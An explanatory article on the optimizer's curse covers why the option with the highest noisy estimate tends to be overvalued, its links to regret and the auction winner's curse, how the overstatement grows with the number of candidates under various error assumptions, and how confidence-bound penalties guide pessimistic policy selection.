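# The optimizer's curse and how pessimism should grow with the breadth of search

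## What is the optimizer's curse?

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be worth less than its estimate. When the estimates contain error, this happens on average even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper about decision analysis, which ranks options by calculated value. The effect occurs wherever people rank things by imperfect measurements, such as when a firm chooses among investment projects or a website operator tests a dozen designs on live visitors.

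Someone who knows about the curse has a reason to lower the estimate for the option they pick. It is harder to say how much to lower it and whether to lower it more when the search covers more options, and the answers depend on how the error arises.

### Estimates and noise

Suppose a chooser compares N candidates using an estimate V(i) of each candidate's true value μ(i), which the chooser cannot see. Smith and Winkler think of the true value as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power, and the estimate as what a $50,000 consulting study delivers. The true value may itself be an average over things nobody can know in advance, so a drilling project worth $2 million on average can still come up dry. This kind of luck makes outcomes vary but averages out to zero, so it does not contribute to the curse.

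Noise is the difference between an estimate and the true value. Analysts usually assume that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the results of many repeated studies of candidate i would average μ(i). Most worked examples also assume that the noise is normal, so the errors follow a bell curve, with about 68% within one standard deviation of zero and about 95% within two. An estimate's standard error is the standard deviation of its error. If the estimate is an average of m independent observations, each with standard deviation σ, the standard error is σ/√m, so halving it takes four times as many observations. For example, if customers' spending at a shop has a standard deviation of $20, an estimate of average spending based on 400 customers has a standard error of $1.

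The chooser picks the candidate with the highest estimate, w (for winner). Its overstatement is V(w) − μ(w), the estimate minus the true value. Smith and Winkler call the average overstatement the expected disappointment. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) call the overstatement itself the selective winner's curse in *Valuing Winners*, a study of how to correct the results of randomized experiments. Ben-Haim (2019) calls it regret in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, though decision theorists normally use that word for something else.

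### Why the winner's estimate is too high

If the estimates are unbiased, the error for any candidate chosen in advance averages zero. But the winner is chosen after the estimates are made, because its estimate is the highest. A candidate ranks highly partly because it is good and partly because its error happens to be in its favor, so top-ranked candidates tend to be overestimated.

The proof takes one line. Let b be the candidate with the highest true value. Then, as Ben-Haim sets it out,

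V(w) − μ(w) ≥ V(w) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The left-hand inequality holds because b is truly the best, so μ(b) is at least μ(w). The right-hand one holds because w has the highest estimate, so V(w) is at least V(b). Over the noise, the last of the three quantities averages zero, because b depends only on the true values, not on the noise, and its estimate is unbiased. The overstatement of the winner therefore averages zero or more.

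The overstatement arises because the candidate with the highest estimate, w, may not be the truly best candidate, b. Someone who could always pick b would not be disappointed on average, because noise would not affect the choice. But noise does affect which candidate is w, and it favours candidates whose estimates it has raised. The average overstatement is zero only if the same truly best candidate has the highest estimate every time. The proof assumes only that the estimates are unbiased. The noise need not be normal, the errors may be related to one another, and some estimates can be far noisier than others.

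Smith and Winkler's first example has three options, all worth zero. Each option's estimate is unbiased, with independent normal noise and a standard error of one. A single estimate is above zero half the time, but the highest of the three is above zero seven times in eight, because it falls below zero only when all three do. The highest estimate averages 0.85. Since the option with that estimate is chosen but is worth zero, its value is overestimated by 0.85 on average.

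The average overestimate scales with the noise in the estimates. If the standard error is $100,000 and the three projects have the same true value, whatever it is, the winning estimate is about $85,000 too high on average. Adding more options increases the overestimate, but each one adds less than the one before.

Whether the errors are independent affects the size of the optimizer's curse, but not its direction. Estimates often share inputs. A company comparing several ways to develop one oil field may use a single guess about how much oil is there, and an error in that guess moves every estimate together. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with equal chances. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chooser picks it, so the average overstatement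 is half the fixed amount. If the errors always agree, the chosen estimate is too high as often as it is too low, so the average overstatement is zero. If they always disagree, the chosen estimate is always too high by the full amount. A shared error can still make a particular forecast badly wrong, but it doesn't change which option looks best.

### Options that really differ

Equal true values are an extreme case. To see what happens when the options differ, Smith and Winkler spaced three true values evenly, at −Δ, 0 and +Δ, and kept the standard error at one. The figures they printed for expected disappointment in 2006 were wrong because of a mistake in their simulation, which Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out. These are some of the corrected values from Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*:

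| Separation Δ, in standard errors | Expected overstatement | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

The overstatement shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because noise then has less effect on which option wins, but it shrinks slowly. At a separation of 1.0, the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time, and the winning estimate is still too high by more than half a standard error on average. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 standard errors for that case, which made the curse seem to fade as soon as the options differed noticeably. The old figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes.

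Even when the chosen option is the best one, its estimated value tends to be too high, because the best option is more likely to be chosen when the error in its estimate is favourable than when it is unfavourable.

### Overstatement and regret

The table has two columns because the forecast may be too high and the choice may be wrong. Regret measures the value lost by a wrong choice. It is μ(b) − μ(w), the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the chosen one. Because this formula does not include the estimates, a chooser who picks the best candidate has zero regret, however inflated the forecast.

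Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, describes the curse in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) as excessive optimism in the naive estimate, and the optimizer may still be deciding perfectly well. For example, the three worthless options have the largest expected overstatement in the table, but their regret is zero because all three are equally good choices.

Overstatement and regret are nevertheless linked. Berman and colleagues bring in a third quantity, the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best candidate, V(w) − μ(b), which they call the global winner's curse. Subtract it from the overstatement and the estimate cancels:

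[V(w) − μ(w)] − [V(w) − μ(b)] = μ(b) − μ(w).

Regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option, equals the overstatement minus the amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds the best available true value. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a blog post by titotal about charity evaluation, gives an example. Intervention A would save 350 lives and intervention B would save 400. The evaluator overestimates A by 100 and B by 10, and so chooses A, which appears to save 450 lives to B's 410. The overstatement is 450 − 350 = 100 lives, and the winner's estimate exceeds the best true value by 450 − 400 = 50. The difference is 50 lives, which is what the evaluator lost by not choosing B.

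When the estimates are unbiased, the middle quantity cannot be negative on average, as the chain of inequalities above implies. (Berman and colleagues derive this from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages.) It follows from the identity that expected regret cannot exceed expected overstatement. If the expected overstatement is small, wrong choices lose little on average, but a large overstatement can occur whether the choices are good or bad.

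For the three options at −1, 0 and +1, the highest estimate averages about 1.22, and the option it belongs to has an average true value of about 0.68, so the overstatement is 0.54. The best option is worth 1, so the highest estimate exceeds the best true value by about 0.22 on average, and expected regret is about 0.32. Smith and Winkler reported this 0.22 as the expected disappointment in 2006. Other entries in the old column also match the gap between the highest estimate and the best true value to within about a hundredth, so the original simulation probably subtracted the true value of the best option instead of the chosen one. If so, the mistake made the curse look less than half its real size at that separation.

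Regret changes differently from overstatement as the options move apart. It is zero when the options are equal, rises to about a third of a standard error when the separation is near one, and falls to about 0.16 at a separation of two, where mistakes are rare. Regret is greatest when the differences are big enough to matter but small enough to be obscured by noise.

In a simulation by titotal, an evaluator compared 30 interventions whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives, using estimates with a standard error of 50 lives. Over 10,000 runs, the median overestimate for the top-ranked intervention was about 50 lives. Choosing that intervention was still a fairly good decision, because it was truly the best in a narrow majority of runs and usually among the top three in the rest.

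### The winner's curse in auctions

A closely related effect was known in auctions decades before 2006. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces it to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who in 1971 were trying to explain why drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico had paid so badly. Suppose a tract is worth the same to every company and each company's experts produce an unbiased estimate of it. The company with the highest estimate will tend to bid the most, so companies tend to win the tracts they have overvalued. A few years later, *On Competitive Bidding* supported the engineers' hypothesis with a formal model and extended it to more general conditions.

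Thaler distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse. In the first, the winning bid exceeds the value of the tract, so the company loses money. In the second, milder version, the tract is worth less than the experts estimated, so the company is disappointed but may still make a profit. This second version is the same overstatement that occurs in the optimizer's curse. In the auction several bidders estimate the value of one object, while in the optimizer's problem one chooser estimates the values of several, but in both cases the highest of many noisy estimates wins.

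The auction adds competition. Bidders see only their own estimates and must choose a price with their rivals in mind. With more rivals, a bidder must offer more to win, but winning is also stronger evidence of having overestimated, which is a reason to bid less. Capen and colleagues wrote that a company should feel "ill" about beating 50 other bidders.

People find this hard to act on. In experiments by Kagel and Levin that Thaler reports, small groups of bidders generally made profits, but groups of six or seven lost $0.88 per auction on average, where a model of rational bidding predicted a profit of $4.68. The subjects bid more aggressively as the number of rivals grew, although the model called for more caution. Someone choosing alone among N candidates has none of these strategic problems, because they can see all N estimates and no rival reacts to them. The number of candidates then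 matters only through its effect on the selection.

### From capital budgeting to a name

The version with a single chooser first appeared in corporate finance. Brown pointed out in 1974 that if a firm considers many investment projects and adopts only a few, the adopted ones will tend to earn less than projected, even when the projections are unbiased across the whole set. *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen, 1992) credits this observation to Brown and to Smidt, who made it a few years later, and explains it as regression to the mean. An unusually high measurement probably contains a favourable error, so a second measurement of the same project would probably be lower. Unusually low measurements regress to the mean too, but the firm rejects those projects and never finds out that it underestimated them.

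The optimizer's curse is easily mistaken for dishonesty or inexperience. Rasmusen cites a 1987 survey by Pruitt and Gitman in which 80% of financial officers at large American companies thought that the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high. Asked why, 37% attributed this to intent and 36% to inexperience. Some of them may have been right, since people who propose projects have reasons to exaggerate. But a firm mostly learns the outcomes of projects it adopts, and many of those would fall short of their forecasts even if the forecasters were honest and experienced.

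Harrison and March extended the point beyond finance in 1984, under the name "postdecision surprise". They showed that decision makers should expect to be disappointed whenever uncertainty is great or there are many alternatives. Thaler illustrates this with an economics department hiring an assistant professor. The more applicants the department interviews, the better the person it will hire, and the more likely that person is to fall short of its expectations.

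Smith and Winkler adopted the term postdecision surprise, measured the effect in simple cases, and proposed a Bayesian correction. They also argued that their own field had not understood the problem well, and that the resulting disappointments might be one reason executives distrust analysts' numbers. Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu had been working independently on a version involving many two-way decisions within one decision tree, and published it in 2007 as "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees". By Gelman's count, the paper has been cited three times, which he blames partly on its title.

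## How fast does the overstatement grow with the number of candidates?

Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim reproduces, cover up to ten equally good options with independent normal noise. On average, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.56 standard errors with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. The third option adds almost 0.3, and the tenth about 0.05. The growth keeps slowing beyond ten but never stops. With a million options the overstatement is 4.86 standard errors, only about three times as large as with ten. Growth is this slow only if the noise is normal or close to it. If very large errors are more common, the overstatement grows faster, sometimes much faster.

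### A bound for any number of candidates

The error in candidate i's estimate is ε(i) = V(i) − μ(i). The winner's overstatement is its error, ε(w), which cannot exceed the largest of the N errors. So any upper bound on the expected largest error also bounds the expected overstatement, whatever the true values are.

The usual limit assumes that the errors are sub-Gaussian, so that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution of some scale σ. The exact condition concerns the error's moment generating function, which is the average of e^(sε) as a function of a number s:

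E[e^(sε)] ≤ e^(s²σ²/2) for every s.

A normal error with standard deviation σ meets this condition with equality. A mean-zero error that stays within a fixed interval also meets it, with σ equal to half the interval's width. For now, suppose each estimate is a single observation, so that σ describes both the observation and the estimate.

Rigollet and Hütter derive the bound in a few lines in their lecture notes, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023). Let M be the largest of the N errors, and let s be any positive number.

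1. By Jensen's inequality, e^(sE[M]) is at most E[e^(sM)], because the exponential function curves upwards.
2. e^(sM) is the largest of the N numbers e^(sε(i)). They are all positive, so the largest is at most their sum.
3. Each of the N terms averages at most e^(s²σ²/2), so the sum averages at most N·e^(s²σ²/2).
4. Taking natural logarithms and dividing by s gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/s + sσ²/2.

This is true for every positive s, so we can pick the value that makes the right-hand side smallest. That value is s = √(2 ln N)/σ, at which the two terms are equal, and the result is

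E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln N).

A rough count shows where the logarithm comes from. A sub-Gaussian error exceeds t with probability at most e^(−t²/2σ²). By the union bound, the probability that at least one of N errors exceeds t is at most N times that. This product falls below one only when t passes σ√(2 ln N), and then it falls quickly. (Confidence penalties for a whole policy class come from the same count.)

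The proof does not require the errors to be independent, since step 2 only adds terms. The bound also limits expected regret, which cannot exceed expected overstatement when the estimates are unbiased. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Expected Soft Maxima of Gaussian Processes* (2026) gives a version of the bound that allows the variables to have different averages. Applied to the estimates themselves, it implies that the highest estimate is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the true value of the best candidate.

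### How loose the bound is

The expected maximum of N independent standard normal errors, κ(N), has no simple formula, but numerical integration gives it to any accuracy. If the candidates are equally good, κ(N) is exactly the expected overstatement in standard errors.

| Candidates N | Exact value κ(N) | Bound √(2 ln N) | Bound too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 62% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 33% |
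| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 8% |

Like the exact value, the bound grows slowly with the number of candidates. Squaring that number multiplies the bound by √2, or about 1.41. The exact value rises by half when the number goes from 1,000 to 1,000,000. But the bound is a poor estimate of the overstatement in a small search, partly because e^(−t²/2) exaggerates how often normal errors are large. For an error more than three standard errors above zero, it gives a 1.1% chance, while the true chance is 0.13%.

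People often use √(2 ln N) as an approximation anyway. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, advise against it unless N is "fantastically large". Even at a billion candidates, it gives 6.44, while the exact value is 6.09. They instead use the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability e^(−γ)/N, or about 0.56/N, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. At a million candidates, this gives 4.87. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that needs no normal tables, (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴, for N between 2 and 100 million.

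The looseness is harmless in a guarantee, but it can make a decision rule miss real signals. DasGupta and colleagues simulated 10,000 noisy measurements, of which 60 contained a real signal about three standard errors in size. A cutoff at √(2 ln N), which is 4.29 here, detected about 6 of the 60 on average. Cutoffs closer to the true typical maximum detected up to about 14, but they also produced more false alarms.

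### When the candidates really differ

Real differences between the candidates reduce the overstatement. In Smith and Winkler's corrected table, three options spaced two standard errors apart produce less overstatement than two equal options. Candidates with no realistic chance of winning add almost nothing, so the overstatement depends on the number of contenders, which can be much smaller than the number of candidates.

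In many searches the candidates are draws from a population, such as the project proposals a firm receives in a year. Suppose their true values are normal with variance s², and their estimates have independent normal errors with variance e². The estimates then have variance s² + e², so the highest one is on average κ(N)·√(s² + e²) above the population average. How much of that lead is real? For any candidate in this model, the expected true lead is a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of the measured lead, and the rest is error. Choosing the highest estimate doesn't change the fraction, because once we know a candidate's estimate, the other estimates carry no further information about its true value. Multiplying the lead by the two fractions gives

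true advantage = κ(N) · s²/√(s² + e²),

overstatement = κ(N) · e²/√(s² + e²).

The true advantage is the winner's true value minus the population average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives this split for language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best. Animal breeders call the first formula the breeder's equation and have long used it to predict how much a herd will improve when they breed from the animals with the best measurements.

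The true advantage and the overstatement are both proportional to κ(N), so their ratio stays at s² to e² as N grows. In titotal's simulation of 30 charity interventions, s was 100 lives and e was 50, and κ(30) is 2.04. If the effects are normal, the formulas give a true advantage of about 183 lives and an overstatement of about 46, close to the median of about 50 that titotal found. A search of 1,000 interventions would find a better one, with a true advantage of about 290 lives, but the overstatement would also rise, to about 72.

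Expected regret also grows, from about 22 lives with 30 interventions to 34 with 1,000. The best of 1,000 is further above average than the best of 30, and the evaluator captures the same share of that lead in both cases, so the amount missed is larger. But in this model, adding candidates never lowers the expected true value of the winner. It can with other kinds of error, as the regret of best-of-N sampling from language models illustrates.

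Hu and Tang checked the split by scoring rewritten instructions on one set of questions and re-scoring the winners on another. The normal formula's estimate of the fraction of the measured lead that was real was off by 0.064 on average. It overestimated this fraction where the true effects were heavy-tailed. Some rewrites did very badly, and a few such failures raise the variance s² without making the good candidates any easier to tell apart.

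The formulas also show the benefit of more precise measurement. *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?* (2019) proves for a normal model that less noise raises the expected true value of the top-ranked options. Suppose e equals s and there are 100 candidates. The winner's true advantage is then 1.77s. Taking four times as many observations per candidate would halve e and raise the advantage to 2.24s. Matching that improvement by widening the search at the old precision would require nearly 800 candidates, and so about eight times the original number of observations.

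### Shared errors and correlated candidates

As in the oil-field example, an error shared by all the candidates moves every estimate by the same amount, so it does not affect which one ranks first. If the shared error averages zero over many searches, it also adds nothing to the expected overstatement. So e² in the formulas above should be the variance of only the unshared part of the error.

Suppose the candidates are equally good and every pair of normal errors has the same positive correlation ρ. The shared part then makes up a fraction ρ of the error variance, and the expected overstatement is √(1 − ρ)·κ(N) standard errors. For 100 candidates with a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.77, the same as for 16 candidates with independent errors. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 0.79, which is less than for three candidates with independent errors.

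Such correlations are common when candidates are variations on one design and face the same test. In Hu and Tang's runs, the model wrote four new versions of an instruction at a time and compared each with the current version on the same questions. Only about 44% to 60% of the error variance was unshared. If the four versions were equally good, the shared error would reduce the expected overstatement from 1.03 standard errors to between 0.68 and 0.80.

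The Sudakov–Fernique inequality is a more general result that covers normal errors with any pattern of correlations. It uses the distance between two candidates, defined as the square root of the average squared difference between their errors. *Extrema of the two-dimensional Discrete Gaussian Free Field* (2017) states that if every distance in one set of candidates is at least as large as the corresponding distance in another, the first set's expected maximum error is also at least as large. Adding the same error to every candidate leaves the distances unchanged, while positive correlation shrinks them if the size of the errors is held fixed.

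Correlation can keep the bound finite even when there are infinitely many options. Suppose a funder can divide a budget among N projects in any proportions, and the value of a mixture is the weighted average of its projects' values. No mixture can be worth more than the best project in it, so Rigollet and Hütter's bound for this case still uses N, even though there are infinitely many mixtures.

Negative correlation increases the overstatement, but only up to a limit. For any number a, the largest error is at most a plus the sum of the amounts by which individual errors exceed a. For normal errors, this bound is tightest on average when a is the value that each error exceeds with probability 1/N. With two candidates, the expected maximum can then be at most 0.80, compared with 0.56 for independent errors, and it reaches 0.80 when one error is always the exact opposite of the other. With 1,000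 candidates, the limit is 3.37, compared with 3.24 for independent errors. In a large search, treating correlated normal errors as independent may therefore greatly exaggerate the overstatement but can understate it only slightly.

### How many observations each candidate needs

So far each estimate has been a single observation. If it is the average of m independent observations, its scale falls from σ to σ/√m, and the bound becomes

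expected overstatement ≤ σ√(2 ln N / m).

To keep the expected overstatement below a tolerance τ, m = 2σ² ln N/τ² observations per candidate are enough, so m grows only with the logarithm of N. For example, suppose a diagnostic rule scores 1 on each past case it gets right and 0 on each it gets wrong, which means σ is at most 1/2. To keep the expected overstatement of the best rule's accuracy below five percentage points, about 460 cases are enough for 10 rules, 1,400 for 1,000 rules and 2,800 for a million.

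Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, derive a more general bound that replaces ln N with mutual information, a measure of how much the choice depends on the noise. It includes the same bound as a special case. They also show that when an analyst reports the top k candidates, their average overstatement is at most σ√(2 ln(N/k)/m). The bound is therefore the same for a funder who adopts the top 10 of 1,000 projects as for one who adopts the best of 100.

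When the number of candidates N goes from 1,000 to 1,000,000, doubling the number of observations m keeps the bound constant. Keeping the exact normal value constant takes 2.25 times as many observations, because κ(N) rises by half. The two requirements differ because the bound is looser at 1,000 candidates than at 1,000,000. They differ more in small searches. Going from 4 candidates to 16 also doubles ln N, so doubling m again keeps the bound constant, but keeping the exact value constant takes nearly three times as many observations.

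The total number of observations needed depends on whether the candidates can share them. A million diagnostic rules can all run on the same 2,800 cases. Website designs cannot share visitors if each visitor sees only one design, so N designs with m visitors each need N times m visitors in total. A thousandfold increase in designs would then require about two thousand times as many visitors, because m would also roughly double.

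### Errors with heavier tails

The bound σ√(2 ln N) requires large errors to be very rare, but some measurements produce them more often. For example, errors may follow a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and has probability e^(−t) of an error with magnitude greater than t. Its moment generating function is 1/(1 − s²) for |s| < 1 and infinite otherwise, so no σ can satisfy the sub-Gaussian condition.

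Rigollet and Hütter call an error sub-exponential with parameter λ if it satisfies the same kind of condition for small s only: E[e^(sε)] ≤ e^(s²λ²/2) whenever |s| ≤ 1/λ. Steps 1 to 4 still work for those values of s, and give E[M] ≤ (ln N)/s + sλ²/2. But the s that would minimize this, √(2 ln N)/λ, is now too large for any N of two or more. The best permitted choice is s = 1/λ, which gives

E[M] ≤ λ(ln N + ½).

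The overstatement can grow this fast. For independent Laplace errors with scale 1, the expected maximum is about ln(N/2) + 0.58. This equals 4.8 standard deviations with 1,000 candidates and 9.7 with a million, compared with 3.24 and 4.86 for normal errors.

Averaging largely removes this problem. The average of m such observations satisfies the condition with λ²/m in place of λ², for s up to m/λ. If m is at least 2 ln N, the best s is within this range and the bound becomes λ√(2 ln N/m), as in the sub-Gaussian case. For a million candidates, 28 observations per candidate are enough. With fewer, both kinds of growth can matter. *Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference* (2020) gives a bound for errors of this type that is the sum of a term in √(ln N) and a term in ln N.

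Heavier tails still may leave the error with no useful moment generating function at all. Suppose we know only that its p-th moment, the average of |ε|^p, is at most σ^p for some p ≥ 1. Let A be the largest of the N absolute errors. Then

(E[A])^p ≤ E[A^p] ≤ E[|ε(1)|^p] + … + E[|ε(N)|^p] ≤ Nσ^p.

The first inequality is Jensen's, and the second holds because the largest of N positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking the p-th root gives E[A] ≤ σN^(1/p). *Adaptive Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Heavy-Tailed Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) states this for independent errors and p between 1 and 2, but the same argument also works for dependent errors and for p above 2.

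*An Introduction to Permutation Processes (version 0.5)* (2024) gives an inequality that yields all three rates. Let ψ be an increasing convex function with ψ(0) = 0, and suppose that ψ(|ε|/c) averages at most one for every candidate. The same two steps then show that E[A] is at most c times ψ⁻¹(N), where ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of ψ. ψ⁻¹(N) is N^(1/p) when ψ(x) is x^p, ln(1 + N) when ψ(x) is e^x − 1, and √(ln(1 + N)) when ψ(x) is e^(x²) − 1. The faster ψ can grow while its average stays finite, the more slowly the overstatement grows with N.

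| What we know about the errors | Bound, in units of its scale | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian | √(2 ln N) | 3.7 | 5.3 | 1.4 times |
| Sub-exponential | ln N + ½ | 7.4 | 14.3 | 1.9 times |
| Finite fourth moment | N^(1/4) | 5.6 | 31.6 | 5.6 times |
| Finite second moment | N^(1/2) | 31.6 | 1,000 | 31.6 times |

Each row measures the scale of the errors differently, so the growth column is the best one to compare. At 1,000 candidates the fourth-moment bound is below the sub-exponential one, and it becomes the larger of the two only in a wider search. The last two rows are worst cases. If the errors are independent draws from one distribution with a finite variance, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives a sharper bound of (N − 1)/√(2N − 1) standard deviations, which is 22 for 1,000 candidates and 707 for a million. But power-law errors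 do cause the overstatement to grow as a power of N. If the chance of an error above t falls in proportion to t^(−a), with a above one, the largest of N independent errors grows as N^(1/a).

Averages of such observations are less reliable. Chang (2026), in *Worst-Case Maximal Inequalities for Heavy-tailed Random Vectors*, calculates how large their expected maximum can get, up to constant factors. The worst case depends on σ, the standard deviation of a single observation, and on B, a measure of the largest error across all candidates in one round of observations (that error's p-th moment is at most B^p). With enough observations, the worst case is proportional to σ√(ln(2N)/m), as it would be for normal errors. With fewer, a larger term that depends on B dominates.

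If B stays the same as the search widens, both terms depend on N and m only through ln(2N)/m, so m still needs to grow only with ln N. B could stay the same when the errors come from a few extreme cases in a shared dataset that disturb every candidate's score at once. But if each candidate has its own independent extreme errors, B can grow as N^(1/p), and the number of observations needed to keep the bound constant then grows roughly as N^(1/(p−1)). With a finite fourth moment (p = 4), going from 1,000 candidates to a million takes about ten times as many observations per candidate, instead of twice as many. The requirement grows faster because a single extreme observation, even after division by m, can make a mediocre candidate look like the best, and each added candidate is another chance to draw one.

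## How do confidence bounds turn the size of a policy class into a penalty?

The bound σ√(2 ln N/m) limits the average overstatement over many searches. Someone who acts on the result of a single search may want a limit that holds for that search with a stated probability, such as 95%. Confidence bounds give such a limit, which also depends on the number of candidates through ln N.

Much of the theory concerns policies. A policy is a decision rule, such as one that maps a patient's records to a diagnosis. The candidates are then the members of a policy class Π, and its size |Π| replaces N.

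### From one policy to a million

Suppose an analyst estimates a policy's value by averaging m independent rewards between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average V(π) differs from the true value μ(π) by more than t with probability at most

2e^(−2mt²).

This is the sub-Gaussian tail again, with σ = 1/2 for each reward and a 2 in front to allow for errors in both directions. To find a limit that fails with probability at most δ, set the expression equal to δ and solve for t:

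t = √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

With 10,000 observations and δ = 0.05, t is about 0.014. An analyst who chose one policy before seeing the data could subtract 0.014 from its estimated value and be at least 95% sure that its true value was no lower than the result.

That is not enough for the winner of a search. If each of a million policies has a 5% chance of missing its limit, as many as 50,000 may miss on average, and a search for the highest estimate tends to find one that missed upwards. The remedy is to make the limits hold for all the policies at once. Allow each policy a failure probability of only δ/|Π|. By the union bound, the probability that any of them fails is then at most δ. Putting δ/|Π| in place of δ gives

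width = √(ln(2|Π|/δ)/(2m)).

Whichever policy the search picks, its limit is one of those that hold. This is uniform convergence in its simplest form.

| Number of policies | Width with m = 10,000 | Observations for a width of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 18,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 53,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.030 | 88,000 |
| 2^1000 | 0.187 | 3,500,000 |

All rows use δ = 0.05. Going from one policy to a million roughly doubles the width. With a million policies, requiring more certainty by lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the width only from 0.030 to 0.033. With σ = 1/2, the earlier bound on the average overstatement is √(ln|Π|/(2m)), or 0.026 for a million policies, so the guarantee for an individual search, at 0.030, is only slightly wider than the guarantee on average.

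A class can easily contain 2^1000 policies. If a clinic distinguishes 1,000 kinds of patient and each may have either of two diseases, there are 2^1000 rules that assign a diagnosis to every kind. With 10,000 past cases, or about ten of each kind, the width is 0.187. It is below one because it depends on the natural logarithm of the number of policies, which is about 693.

The width is still valid when the policies' errors are closely related, but it is larger than necessary. Two policies that differ only on one rare kind of patient have almost the same error, yet the formula counts them as two separate policies.

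### Choosing by the lower bound

The amount subtracted is the penalty, R(π), which can differ between policies. It is larger for a policy with fewer observations. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with one that uses the measured variance can also make the penalty smaller for a policy whose rewards vary little. Pessimistic selection picks the policy w with the highest lower confidence bound, V(w) − R(w).

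Let c be any policy one might compare w with, such as the best in the class. If every lower bound holds, then

μ(w) ≥ V(w) − R(w) ≥ V(c) − R(c).

The first inequality holds because w's own lower bound does, and the second because w has the highest lower bound. Subtracting from μ(c) gives

μ(c) − μ(w) ≤ R(c) + [μ(c) − V(c)].

The right-hand side is the comparator's true value minus its lower bound, and *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) states the result in this form. If the comparator's estimate is at least its true value, the regret is at most the comparator's penalty, R(c). If the estimate is below the true value by no more than the penalty, the regret is at most 2R(c). *Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proves the 2R(c) bound.

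The penalty often doesn't need to be doubled. The lower bounds must hold for every policy in the class, but the term in square brackets involves only the comparator, which does not depend on the data, so that term needs no union bound. With a million policies and 10,000 observations, the two terms are about 0.030 and 0.014, so the regret is at most about 0.043 (summed before rounding) with probability at least 95%. Doubling the penalty would give a bound of 0.059.

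The penalties of all the other policies have dropped out. This is an advantage over the greedy rule, which picks the policy with the highest estimate. The greedy rule's regret is at most [μ(c) − V(c)] + [V(w) − μ(w)], where the last term is the winner's overstatement and can be as large as the error of the worst-measured policy in the class.

For example, suppose one policy succeeds 60% of the time and has been tried on 10,000 cases, while a thousand others succeed 50% of the time and have been tried on ten cases each. At least one of the thousand will almost certainly succeed in nine or ten of its ten cases, so the greedy rule picks it and loses ten percentage points. With δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.023 for the first policy and 0.73 for each of the others. The first policy's lower bound is then about 0.58, while a policy that succeeded in all ten cases has a lower bound of only 0.27.

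The same inequality holds when the chosen policy is compared with any policy, not only the best one. So if the best policy is poorly measured, the chooser still loses little to any good policy that is well measured. Jin, Ren and colleagues state in a corollary that the chosen policy's regret is at most the smallest value, over all policies, of a policy's own regret plus twice its penalty.

The greedy rule needs good data on everything that any policy in the class might do, while a pessimist needs good data only on what one good policy would do. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes the pessimist's condition as arguably the weakest that allows accurate learning of the best achievable value. The size of the class still matters because R(c) contains ln|Π|. Adding a million bad policies to the class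 raises the penalty on the good one, even if the chooser never picks any of them.

### Classes with infinitely many policies

A rule with an adjustable number, such as "diagnose the disease if the test result exceeds t", belongs to an infinite class, so ln|Π| is infinite. But many of the policies are nearly the same, and mathematicians have several ways of counting only those that differ.

One way is to cover the class with a finite set of policies, so that every policy in the class is within a small distance ε of a member of the set. The size of the smallest such set is the covering number. The analyst applies the union bound to the finite set and adds a small term to account for the distance.

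Suppose a policy has ten parameters between 0 and 1, and that its estimated value and true value each change by no more than the largest change in any parameter. A grid with 1,000 positions for each parameter puts every policy within 0.0005 of a grid point. The grid has 10^30 points, whose natural logarithm is 69, so with 10,000 observations and δ = 0.05 the width is 0.060. Moving from the grid point to the actual policy adds up to 0.0005 each for the estimated and true values, which brings the total to about 0.061. A grid ten times finer for each parameter gives 0.069. The logarithm of the covering number grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but only slowly as the grid gets finer.

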